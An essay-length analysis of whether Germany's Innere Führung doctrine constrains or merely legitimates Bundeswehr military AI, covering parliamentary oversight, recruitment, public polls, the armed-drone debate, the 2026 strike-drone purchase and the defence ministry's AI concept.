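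Voters question the purpose of a war when their soldiers may die in it. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) argues that autonomous weapons would let an aggressive state attack without risking its own soldiers and so face less scrutiny at home. Remote-controlled weapons have the same effect, but a state can use only a limited number because they need operators and can be jammed. *The AI Risk Spectrum* mentions studies suggesting that countries start conflicts more readily when they can rely on autonomous systems instead of troops. That is plausible, though there have been few chances to observe it in real wars.

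The obvious reply is that automation saves soldiers' lives. Supporters of Innere Führung must take this especially seriously, because they want the army to treat soldiers as people with rights and dignity. They can't defend sending a patrol out in an unarmoured vehicle to make the Bundestag think harder about the mission. If fewer soldiers die, parliament has to find another way to make the government justify its wars.

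The problem mainly concerns wars of choice. If an enemy attacks Germany or its allies, missiles may kill voters at home no matter how many robots are at the front. Germany is now planning mostly for such a war. Only about 730 of its soldiers were on missions abroad in November 2026, not counting NATO commitments such as the brigade in Lithuania.

The Bundestag must consent to armed missions abroad, which already forces a public debate. But the 2005 act on parliamentary participation defines such missions by the involvement of Bundeswehr soldiers. A strike abroad by 20 operators in Germany would therefore count. If a contractor ran the whole strike, a government might argue that no soldier was involved, though judges would probably reject that argument. The Bundestag could rule out this argument by tying the consent requirement to the use of German weapons, whoever operates them.

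### Elections and the citizens' own responsibility

Citizens also control the army through elections and parliament, however few soldiers there are. Güler lists the constitutional rules for parliamentary control. The budget must show the army's size and basic organisation, the defence minister answers to the Bundestag, and the Bundestag decides whether the country is in a state of defence. If the government uses soldiers to support the police in an internal emergency, it must withdraw them when the Bundestag demands it.

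Güler concludes that members of parliament are responsible for the Bundeswehr itself as well as for its missions. Since they represent the citizens, the citizens share responsibility for how the army is equipped, possibly including its AI. She derives a duty to modernise from soldiers' constitutional right to bodily integrity. Because parliament sends soldiers into danger, it owes them the best possible equipment, and it may give them any weapon that national or international law does not forbid. However, she argues that if parliament treated this duty as absolute, protecting soldiers would become an excuse for delegating responsibility.

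Güler sees no need for a debate about AI and Innere Führung as long as a soldier makes the final decision to fire. This view is too narrow, because an officer can approve forty buildings on a machine's list without being able to judge any of them. Voters have a similar problem, because they can answer for equipment only if they can find out what it does. Germany has published neither the full AI concept nor how its new drones behave when the radio link fails. Some secrecy is necessary, but it makes citizens less able to carry the responsibility she gives them.

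*Gradual Disempowerment* argues that governments respond to citizens partly because they need their taxes, work and military service. States funded by oil revenue need their citizens less and can ignore them more easily. If AI made a government similarly independent of its citizens, elections might continue but give them less influence.

Germany is far from that point. It still needs people, and in 2026 it offers new recruits at least 2,600 euros a month, plus up to 3,500 euros towards a driving licence if they serve for a year. Elections and parliament are therefore a good reply when the question is which weapons to buy or which war to join. They help less against an unlawful operation that is over in an afternoon, years before the next election.

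### A larger army

Germany also plans to have more soldiers. The Bundestag's *Gesetz zur Modernisierung des Wehrdienstes* (2025), the military service law that took effect at the start of 2026, sets targets for every year until 2035. The army is slightly ahead of schedule, according to the October figures in Wiegold's *Personalstärke Oktober 2026* (2026).

| | Active soldiers | Reservists |
|---|---|---|
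| Actual, 31 October 2026 | 190,600 | about 75,000 |
| Target for 2026 | 186,000–190,000 | 70,000–80,000 |
| Target for 2030 | 204,000–212,000 | 140,000–160,000 |
| Target for 2035 | 255,000–270,000 | at least 200,000 |

The number of active soldiers has risen by 6,400 in a year. The table includes only reservists with an assigned post in the armed forces.

The new service is voluntary. The Bundesregierung's *New attractive military service plan passed* explains that all 18-year-olds receive a questionnaire, which men must answer and women may. From July 2027, men born in 2008 or later must also have a medical examination. Conscription would apply without a further law in a state of defence, or in a state of tension, the formal stage of alert before it. At any other time, the Bundestag would have to pass a new law to bring conscription back, and could provide for a lottery if there were more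 suitable men than the army needed. Defence minister Boris Pistorius said in November that Germany would not need conscription for the foreseeable future if recruitment continued at the same rate.

The army's growth should help with values and knowledge. About 14,200 soldiers are serving for less than two years, and many will soon be civilians again. Reservists may be even better suited to this role, because they live and work among civilians between exercises. A lottery would bring in the widest range of young men, including those who would never have volunteered, but successful recruitment makes a lottery less likely. Women make up only 14 percent of the soldiers, so the army will continue to differ from society in at least that respect.

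Enlarging the army does much less to preserve soldiers' ability to refuse. An army can gain 70,000 soldiers while the number who help decide on strikes falls. The American corps that needed so few people for targeting with Maven could have employed those it no longer needed there as guards or drivers. Some of them might still hear of an unlawful strike, but they could no longer stop it by refusing to work on it.

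From 2027 the defence ministry must report to the Bundestag twice a year on the army's growth. The Bundestag has asked for figures broken down by soldiers' status and length of service, which will not show how many take part in using force. The ministry could add the number of soldiers who select, check or approve targets, and how many of these jobs contractors hold. It could give the details to the defence committee in confidence.

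### What Germans tell pollsters

Masuhr and Schaal (2026), both at the Bundeswehr's university in Hamburg, asked in *Die Einschläge kommen näher* whether the German public would accept military AI. The polling company Civey ran the survey in three rounds between August and December 2025, recruiting adults online, using quotas and weighting the answers to match the population. The national results come from a sample of 2,500 people, with a statistical error of 2.5 percentage points, and exclude extra samples from the Hamburg area.

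Of those asked, 76 percent agreed that protecting soldiers' lives should take priority over concerns about autonomous systems, and 4 percent disagreed. Eighty-seven percent wanted humans to keep control of AI systems. If the same people answered both questions, at least 63 percent must have held both views.

Masuhr and Schaal call this a paradox because robots at the front would need more autonomy to be as effective as possible, and more autonomy may mean less human control. But the respondents' wishes weren't necessarily inconsistent, since a soldier who steers a drone from a bunker is safer and still in control. Safety and control conflict only when keeping control gets soldiers killed, for example when a jammed drone turns back and infantry have to attack in its place. The survey did not cover what people would want in that case.

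The question also set soldiers' lives against rather vague "concerns". If it had mentioned a school near the target, fewer people would probably have put soldiers first. Masuhr and Schaal recommend that later research also cover the protection of civilians.

The wording of the question affected the answers. When asked about "autonomous weapon systems (such as drones)", 41 percent of respondents were opposed and 27 percent in favour. This wording is ambiguous, because many drones are remote-controlled and some respondents may have been thinking of those. When the question made clear that the machine would decide to kill, opposition rose and support fell by about ten points each. Only about a quarter wanted Germany to ban AI in weapons altogether, so many people who dislike autonomous weapons seem to accept other military uses of AI.

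Two other polls that Masuhr and Schaal cite suggest that support for human control falls when people hear about its drawbacks. In October 2025, 81 percent of respondents told the TÜV association, which represents technical inspection companies, that they wanted humans to have clear final responsibility. In February 2026, the news outlet POLITICO asked Germans to choose between AI systems and human decisions, noting that AI was less transparent and humans were slower. Human decisions were preferred by 47 percent and AI by 33 percent. The questions differ too much for a strict comparison, but a government that asks only whether people want human control will find that most say yes.

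Masuhr and Schaal read their results as a public mandate to use military AI, provided that humans keep effective control, people can trace how the AI reached its decisions, and stricter standards apply to killing. This summarizes the answers fairly, but the answers are a weak basis for a mandate. On many questions, 20 to 30 percent of respondents chose "neither", and 60 percent said they could hardly judge military threats because they did not know which sources to trust.

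As a remedy, Masuhr and Schaal mainly propose that the Bundeswehr communicate better, by explaining publicly how it will build the principles of Innere Führung into AI systems and certify them. This would be useful, especially if it covered failures. But the Bundeswehr has an interest in winning acceptance for its weapons, so its explanations can't replace what former soldiers tell their friends.

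Nobody appears to have published a representative survey of German soldiers on autonomous weapons, and Masuhr and Schaal point out that a survey of the general population can't show what soldiers think. Hofstetter and Verbovszky drew on interviews with only ten officers, and the West Point experiment did not test whether cadets would refuse an order. The Bundeswehr could ask its soldiers anonymously whether they would confirm a doubtful target under pressure from a superior, and whom they would tell if they thought a strike was unlawful. It should report the answers of drone crews and targeting staff separately, because in a highly automated force they might be the only ones able to refuse.

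## Whether the doctrine constrains German military AI or only legitimates it

The weapons and software that the ministry has bought partly determine what a soldier can refuse and on what grounds. German politicians and officials often appeal to Innere Führung, or to the values behind it, when they argue about such purchases. An appeal *constrains* a decision if the decision would have been different without it, and *legitimates* a decision already made if it makes that decision more acceptable to parliament, the public or the troops.

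Suppose the ministry plans to buy a drone that attacks by itself if it loses its radio link. If an official cites the doctrine to object that no soldier could answer for such an attack, and the ministry pays more for a version that turns back, the doctrine has constrained the purchase. If the ministry instead buys the original drone and adds a foreword about the citizen in uniform, the foreword only legitimates the purchase. An appeal to the doctrine can also do both, since the version that turns back is easier to defend in the Bundestag. Legitimation needn't be dishonest, because good decisions also need to be explained.

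Nobody can observe what would have happened without the appeal to Innere Führung, so the test relies on indirect evidence. It helps to know whether the appeal came before the decision, whether a contract, design or timetable changed afterwards, and whether money or party politics would have produced the same change. People can also use the doctrine's ideas without naming it, for instance by arguing that someone on the spot must judge the danger to civilians. But if every moral argument counted as Innere Führung, the test would be too easy to pass, because people in countries without the doctrine also worry about civilians.

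### The armed-drone debate

In June 2018 Germany leased the Heron TP, a large Israeli drone that can watch an area for hours. The lease allowed only unarmed reconnaissance, according to Shephard Media's *Germany bites the bullet and arms Heron TPs*. The governing Christian Democrats and Social Democrats (SPD) had agreed that the Bundestag would decide separately whether to arm the drone, after a thorough legal and ethical assessment.

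The defence ministry's main argument for arming the drones was that it would protect soldiers. BMVg's *Bericht des Bundesministeriums der Verteidigung an den Deutschen Bundestag zur Debatte* (2020) describes an attack on the German camp in Kunduz on 31 August 2019. Soldiers watched through an unarmed drone as the Taliban set up a rocket position and fired eight rockets, four of which landed in the camp. The pictures gave the soldiers time to take cover, and nobody was hurt, but an armed drone could have destroyed the launchers. Drone pilots told the ministry that they were "condemned to watch" when comrades were ambushed. Soldiers who had served abroad complained that ethical debates neglected their own dignity and basic rights, and the army's duty of care towards them.

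Critics replied that armed drones might move the risk from soldiers to bystanders, and that pilots in no danger themselves might fire more readily. They also feared that armed drones would be a step towards machines that decide to kill. An SPD project group later asked whether soldiers might end up in as much danger as before if commanders sent convoys on riskier missions because an armed drone was flying overhead.

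Both sides of the debate over armed drones used ideas central to Innere Führung, although the ministry does not appear to have named the doctrine in its report. Supporters saw the soldier as a person with rights, whom the state must not expose to needless danger, while critics saw the soldier as someone who has to judge the harm he does. Since the doctrine contains both ideas, it could not settle whether to arm the drones, though it could help shape the conditions for doing so.

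Politicians disagreed about who was to blame for the delay. The SPD (2021) blamed the ministry, which held its first public discussion only in May 2020, during the first wave of the pandemic, and declared the debate finished two months later. When the SPD's leader, Norbert Walter-Borjans, called the debate insufficient, Franke (2021), in *Drohnenkrieg*, replied that Germans had discussed hardly any other security topic as intensively in years. AFP's *Germany to get weaponised drones for the first time* (2022) attributes the delay to strong opposition from the SPD.

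The SPD has a point about the years before 2020, when the ministry had not organised the debate the coalition had promised. The party itself largely caused the later delay. After a hearing on 5 October 2020, its members on the defence committee supported arming the drones. Forum DL21 (2020), a group on the SPD's left, pointed out that this went against a 2013 resolution of the party executive. The party's leaders wanted more discussion and set up the project group in March 2021. It finished in October, shortly after a federal election, so the leaders may also have wanted to keep the dispute out of the campaign.

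The group had thirteen members, including a former justice minister, a peace researcher, a professor of international law and a captain from the soldiers' association. All but two agreed that Germany could consider arming its drones for missions abroad. The whole group, including the two dissenters, agreed on strict conditions:

- Germany must expressly prohibit extralegal killings.
- Only humans may decide to use weapons, and they must be in the area of operations, where they can judge the danger to soldiers and civilians themselves.
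- The government must publish a binding concept for using armed drones.
- The Bundestag's mandate for each mission must expressly allow them.
- Those who make the decisions must receive the best possible training, support and aftercare.

The requirement to be in the area comes closest to the argument from personal responsibility. It is stricter than current policy on human control, which a commander can satisfy by setting a weapon's limits before launch, without ever seeing the target.

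Some of these conditions changed little, because the ministry had already accepted them in 2020. It had promised that pilots would normally work in the area of operations. A staff officer or someone more senior would usually approve each strike with a legal adviser, and the decision would go higher if civilian casualties were likelier. The crew could break off an attack at any time. But the SWP (2020) observed that the ministry's principles took up demands from the SPD, so the party may have influenced them before the project group existed. In that case, the principles both constrained how Germany would use the drones and helped win votes for the drones.

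The Bundestag's budget committee approved the weapons on 6 April 2022, six weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Jennings (2022) reports that the committee set aside about 150 million euros, and that the Bundeswehr presented the decision as a way to better protect soldiers on missions abroad. According to Shephard Media, the troops may use the missiles only with parliament's explicit approval. The invasion made the decision easier but wasn't the only reason for it, since the SPD's project group had opened the way more than four months earlier.

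Ethical appeals therefore seem to have delayed the purchase by about a year and a half, from the hearing to the vote, and to have made the conditions somewhat stricter. This is the clearest case of constraint in the German debate, but it is weaker evidence for Innere Führung in particular, because the SPD's argument did not depend on Baudissin's ideas. The SPD argued as a party of peace in the tradition of Willy Brandt. SPD Berlin's *Für eine verantwortungsvolle Rüstungspolitik* (2021) rejected a former defence minister's description of armed drones as "ethically neutral" and insisted on judging every weapon ethically.

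The delay probably mattered less to soldiers in Afghanistan than both sides assumed. The ministry estimated that it would need at least a year to prepare the first armed drones. Even if parliament had agreed in July 2020, the drones would have arrived about when the last German troops were leaving. The work took longer than that after the 2022 vote. In its December 2022 answer to parliament, *Bewaffnete unbemannte Luftfahrzeuge für die Bundeswehr*, the government expected a first armed capability in mid-2024. The Bundestag's budget committee was still clearing weapons for the Heron TP in November 2026, according to Großwald's *Bundestag Budget Committee Clears Six Bundeswehr Projects Worth Nearly EUR 1.5 Billion* (2026).

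### The strike drones of February 2026

On 25 February 2026 the budget committee approved the Bundeswehr's first purchase of attack drones, as AFP's *German MPs approve military drones deal with start-ups Stark, Helsing* (2026) reports. Defense News' *Once reluctant Germany goes big on one way attack drones* (2026) puts the initial contracts for Helsing's HX-2 and Stark's Virtus at 268 million euros each. *Bundestag approves kamikaze drones* (2026) adds that the ministry plans to buy tens of thousands of drones in all and to equip the brigade in Lithuania first.

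The committee also cut the ministry's long-term plans by more than half. According to DroneXL (2026), the original contracts could have grown to 1.46 billion euros for Helsing and 2.86 billion for Stark, about 4.3 billion in total. Lawmakers limited each company to 1 billion and required the ministry to come back to parliament before spending more. (Defense News describes the billion as an addition to the initial order, so the real ceiling may be somewhat higher.)

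Cost, oversight, investors and ethics could each have been behind the cut. Lawmakers also had to consider whether the drones worked.

| Concern | What the committee or ministry did about it |
|---|---|
| Price of the first order | Approved it in full |
| Parliament's control of later spending | Cut the ceiling, required reports and a new vote |
| Whether the drones work | Included a right to cancel if they fail qualification |
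| Peter Thiel's stake in Stark | Obtained a written assurance from the company |
| How the drones select targets | No condition made public |

Oversight was the stated reason for the lower ceiling and probably the main one. In their proposal, which DroneXL quotes from Reuters, lawmakers warned that without parliamentary control the ministry could in effect commit billions over a long period. They had reason to worry, since about five weeks later the ministry was planning to buy Rheinmetall's loitering munitions for up to 2.4 billion euros, according to Table.Media's *The federal government plans to purchase Rheinmetall combat drones* (2026). That was more than twice the limit parliament had set for each of the other two companies.

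Thiel, an American investor who supports Donald Trump, attracted most of the political criticism. Connor and Shelton (2026), in *Germany news*, report that the governing parties approved the deal while the Greens and the Left objected, particularly to Thiel's involvement. Großwald's *Bundestag Approves Helsing HX-2 and Stark Defence Virtus Loitering Munition Procurement* suggests that the committee's conditions were partly a response to this criticism. But the lawmakers' proposal did not mention Thiel, and an equal limit for both companies is enough to explain why Stark lost about 65 percent of its possible total and Helsing 32 percent. The defence minister and the SPD's defence budget expert, Andreas Schwarz, accepted Stark's assurance that Thiel had no say in its operations.

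The Bundeswehr is testing the drones and training soldiers at the same time to save months, which raises the risk that soldiers will learn to use drones that later fail. Lawmakers therefore demanded regular reports. The Bundeswehr apparently expects an effective hit rate of at least 25 percent under combat conditions, according to hartpunkt's *Loitering Munition* (2026). The Bundeswehr has published no figure for how often the drones may propose or attack a wrong target.

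The doctrine had no visible effect on the vote. Nobody involved seems to have publicly asked what a soldier must see before confirming an attack, or made funding conditional on the answer. The SPD had spent a year and a half debating whether remotely piloted drones should carry missiles, and it now approved drones whose software can propose targets. Schwarz told Defense News that Germany had to face the world as it was. By the test, appeals to Innere Führung did not constrain this purchase, and they did little to legitimate it either, because the war in Ukraine already provided the justification.

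Tobias Pflüger, a former Bundestag member for the Left, was harsher in an article for the antimilitarist research group IMI (2026) just before the vote. He noted that the ministry was buying the drones without the ethical criteria that had been central in 2020 and 2021. He argued that those criteria had served to legitimate armed drones, and complained that the public now discussed only whether the new ones worked. On this view, politicians used ethics to get the first armed drones accepted and dropped it once they no longer needed it.

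Pflüger underestimates the earlier debate, which delayed a purchase that the ministry wanted quickly. Many of the old criteria also fit the new drones poorly, because the SPD had written them for missions abroad. A ban on extralegal killings or a rule about parliamentary mandates would make little difference to a brigade defending Lithuania against Russian tanks. But Lithuania has towns and busy roads, so it would still make sense to require that someone who can judge the danger to civilians makes the decision. The government does not seem to have explained why it no longer insists on this. Pflüger is right to object, although parliament could have restored the condition and still bought the drones.

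The doctrine may have had an effect that outsiders can't see. According to DroneXL, the Bundeswehr has had both drones modified. The ministry may have rejected some automatic function because no soldier could answer for it. The ministry could settle the question by naming one function that it demanded or refused for this reason, without revealing how the drone works.

### Three clauses in the AI concept

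The ministry does name the doctrine in its AI concept, which took effect six weeks after the vote. The public version contains three instructions that can conflict:

- The use of AI must be consistent with the values, norms and principles of Innere Führung.
- Those who apply the concept should make responsible use of AI possible and not substantially restrict or delay it.
- In weighing ethical questions, they have to take account of changes in "normative preferences" in times of crisis and conflict.

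The German defence ministry (BMVg) calls the instruction about delay the guiding consideration for all the concept's requirements, and it is the only instruction that governs how the rest are applied. The sentence about Innere Führung is worded as a duty, but the ministry doesn't say who checks compliance or what happens if a system fails.

Suppose a project team wants officers to describe what they see in a video before the software shows its own label. The extra step would add three months to development and twenty seconds to each target. A team member who cares about Innere Führung has a good argument for it, but a colleague under pressure can call three months a substantial delay. The first could reply that the ministry protects only *responsible* use from delay, and that a screen that discourages judgment isn't responsible. This is the better reading of the concept, but someone on the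 team has to argue for it.

The ministry describes the documentation and transparency duties in the EU's AI Act as bureaucratic hurdles that can slow the growth of military capabilities, and it wants staff always to check whether the military exemption applies. Secrecy is a good reason not to publish how a weapon works, but it doesn't justify failing to keep records, which the ministry requires elsewhere in the same concept.

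Other passages could constrain purchases more. Where the exemption applies, the ministry promises to buy and use only AI systems that meet legal and ethical standards. It also wants to avoid closed, proprietary software where possible, so that the Bundeswehr can examine algorithms and keep control of its data. A buyer who followed both policies might have to reject a product. But for systems that outside companies develop, the ministry asks for validation against NATO's principles, which do not include the soldier's conscience.

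The instruction about normative preferences is the hardest to reconcile with the doctrine. It can be read as a warning that frightened people accept things in wartime that they would reject in peacetime, or as permission for planners to relax their standards in a crisis. The next sentence supports the second reading, since the ministry asks there for ethical principles to be reviewed and, if necessary, adjusted to keep up with technology and to face an enemy whose conduct is incompatible with German values. The ministry ties any adjustment to international law, however, so nobody could use the passage to justify a war crime.

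Planners could still adjust a great deal within the law, such as how much time an officer has to look at a target. But a doctrine developed in response to the Wehrmacht's crimes should be hardest to relax in a crisis, and the ministry declares the doctrine's core unchangeable in its own regulation. The ministry could remove the conflict by stating which principles must stay the same even in a crisis.

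The ministry openly wants to build public support and help shape the debate by explaining the benefits of AI and why the Bundeswehr needs it. This is normal for a ministry, but the public version covers how to win acceptance for AI in more detail than how Innere Führung could stop a project. Unless the classified text contains a procedure for stopping one, the clause is more likely to legitimate the Bundeswehr's AI than to constrain it.

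### Too little regulation or too much caution

Before the concept existed, Sauer had called for something firmer in *Drei Thesen zur nationalen Regulierung von Autonomie in Waffensystemen*. He wanted a binding national guideline from which each part of the armed forces could derive its own tactics. Under its two main rules, the Bundeswehr would keep meaningful human control over its weapons, and it would give up any weapon that could not guarantee such control, as well as any aimed only at people, for instance by recognising body heat or the way someone walks.

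Sauer expected that almost every weapon would soon be able to act autonomously at the push of a button. He therefore thought it pointless to define a separate class of autonomous weapons by features such as lethality or the ability to learn, and argued that governments should instead ask what the human and the machine each do, when and where. The ministry still defines lethal autonomous weapons by the kind of features he dismissed, but its distinction between air, sea and city follows his approach. The concept fills part of the gap he described, but doesn't go as far as he did in one important case, infantry using a loitering munition in a city. Sauer says a human must select and engage the target there, while the ministry says only that more human interaction may be necessary.

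Sauer also argues that such rules would not weaken the Bundeswehr, because he thinks it has no use for autonomous weapons against people. That is plausible for a frigate, where his rules allow automatic defence. It is less convincing in a city, where an enemy who jams the radio link can stop a drone that waits for human approval. Sauer replies that soldiers would not want to trust the software there, since it copes badly with new situations and opponents can deceive it. That was a strong argument in 2022, when he cited self-driving cars that ran past slightly altered stop signs, but it weakens as the software improves. The case for human control in cities will then have to rest on responsibility, even if human control makes the Bundeswehr somewhat less effective.

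Verbovszky, who worked with Hofstetter on turning values into technical requirements, thinks Germany has suffered from too much restraint. He calls the cause "structural pacifism". West Germany defined itself against its militarist past, and its politicians came to prefer security policies that suited this identity over ones that worked. Because many ministries and parties have a say, officials design a proposal to be acceptable to everyone before any committee sees it, a practice Verbovszky calls "reverse consensus".

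If he is right, anyone who looks only at votes and contracts will underestimate the constraint. Officials who expect the Bundestag to reject a weapon will never propose it, and no record will show that they held back. This would help explain why, until early 2024, most German military AI projects were meant to protect soldiers or support decisions rather than to attack. But it doesn't show that Innere Führung was the cause, because officials may have been thinking of voters, coalition partners or the budget. The 2026 purchase suggests that structural pacifism has weakened considerably, since the dispute over attack drones was mainly about money and an investor.

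The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, which published Sauer's essay in a volume on Innere Führung and AI, now puts more weight on speed. *Mehr KI für Verteidigung und Resilienz* (Zowislo-Grünewald, Beitzinger et al., 2026) summarises ideas from a workshop with 53 German and Estonian participants. It argues that overcautious leaders, a low tolerance for mistakes and a rigid precautionary principle hold back innovation. It calls for the Bundeswehr to use the full scope of the law rather than exceed its requirements, and for each operator to control more drones. It also proposes weapons that decide and act by themselves within a fixed zone, although a human could step in.

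They want to keep ethical rules, and their list includes an ethics board, clear rights to overrule the machine, records of decisions, and ethical requirements in the specifications. But they mention Innere Führung only once, in brackets, as part of the training for a kind of Hippocratic oath for people who develop or use military AI. They give it no role in deciding which weapons to buy. Like the doctrine, they expect leaders to admit mistakes and let subordinates act on their own initiative, though they don't seem to notice the similarity.

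Pflüger looks at a later stage of procurement than Zowislo-Grünewald and colleagues do, which partly explains why they disagree about how much caution there is. He describes a vote that attached no ethical conditions to a weapon, while they describe the years of planning before a project reaches parliament. German procurement could well be too slow in planning and still get too little scrutiny at the final vote. Setting ethical conditions at the start of a project would then cause less delay than raising objections at the end, when the manufacturer has already designed the screen.

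### The charge that the doctrine is unfit for war

Some soldiers have doubted the doctrine from the beginning, partly because it made life in the barracks less harsh. In 1969 Major General Hellmut Grashey, the army's deputy chief, called Innere Führung a mask that the Bundeswehr could finally take off. He was describing a doctrine that only legitimated the new army, by helping West Germans to accept it, and had little to do with how soldiers should fight. His remark caused a scandal, which suggests that many people took the doctrine more seriously than he did.

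Automation gives the critics a better argument than they had in 1969. An army that gives its soldiers time to judge may lose to one that doesn't. The ministry expects opponents to hand more decisions about attacks to autonomous systems, which would make combat faster and deadlier for German troops. Critics can argue that a doctrine from the 1950s assumes a pace of fighting that no longer exists, and that soldiers would die because the army put their moral education first.

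Supporters can partly answer this. Innere Führung requires prompt obedience as well as judgment, and it doesn't require a ship's crew to discuss each incoming missile. Soldiers can exercise much of their judgment before a fight, when they choose the area, the time limit and the kinds of target. Mission command can also make an army faster, because junior leaders don't have to wait for permission.

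The objection remains strong wherever a human check takes time and the enemy skips it. Supporters then have to say how much military disadvantage they would accept, and German officials rarely do. The defence ministry promises that the doctrine secures both maximum performance and maximum freedom, and Sauer expects no disadvantage from regulation. If that were always true, the doctrine would never require a slower weapon or a more demanding procedure, and it would constrain very little. To defend the doctrine convincingly, supporters would have to name some cases in which Germany should accept a disadvantage, such as when checking each target in an inhabited city, and others in which it should not, such as when stopping missiles at sea.

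### What soldiers know about it

Even a well-drafted clause has little effect on how a soldier uses targeting software if the soldier has never understood the doctrine. There seems to be no recent representative survey of how well German soldiers know Innere Führung. The Bundeswehr's social scientists surveyed the troops about it in 2013, but many of those soldiers have since left, and the survey was done well before the current targeting software was introduced.

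Other evidence is indirect. Soldiers' petitions to the parliamentary commissioner show that many of them know and use one of the rights connected with the doctrine, but a soldier who knows how to complain about an unfair superior may never have connected Innere Führung with drones. The ten officers whom Hofstetter interviewed named very different values. Ten interviews can't show what the whole army thinks, but they suggest that a survey should also ask what soldiers understand by the doctrine, not only whether they have heard of it or approve of it, because two people can approve of it and mean different things.

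A useful survey would ask about concrete situations. It could ask drone operators what they would do if the software classified a lorry as a launcher but the video was too blurred to confirm it, and whether they thought they were free to say no. It could ask procurement staff whether they had ever changed a requirement because of Innere Führung, and if so, how. The operators' answers would show whether they could apply the doctrine under pressure, and procurement staff could provide the examples of constraint that are missing from the public record.
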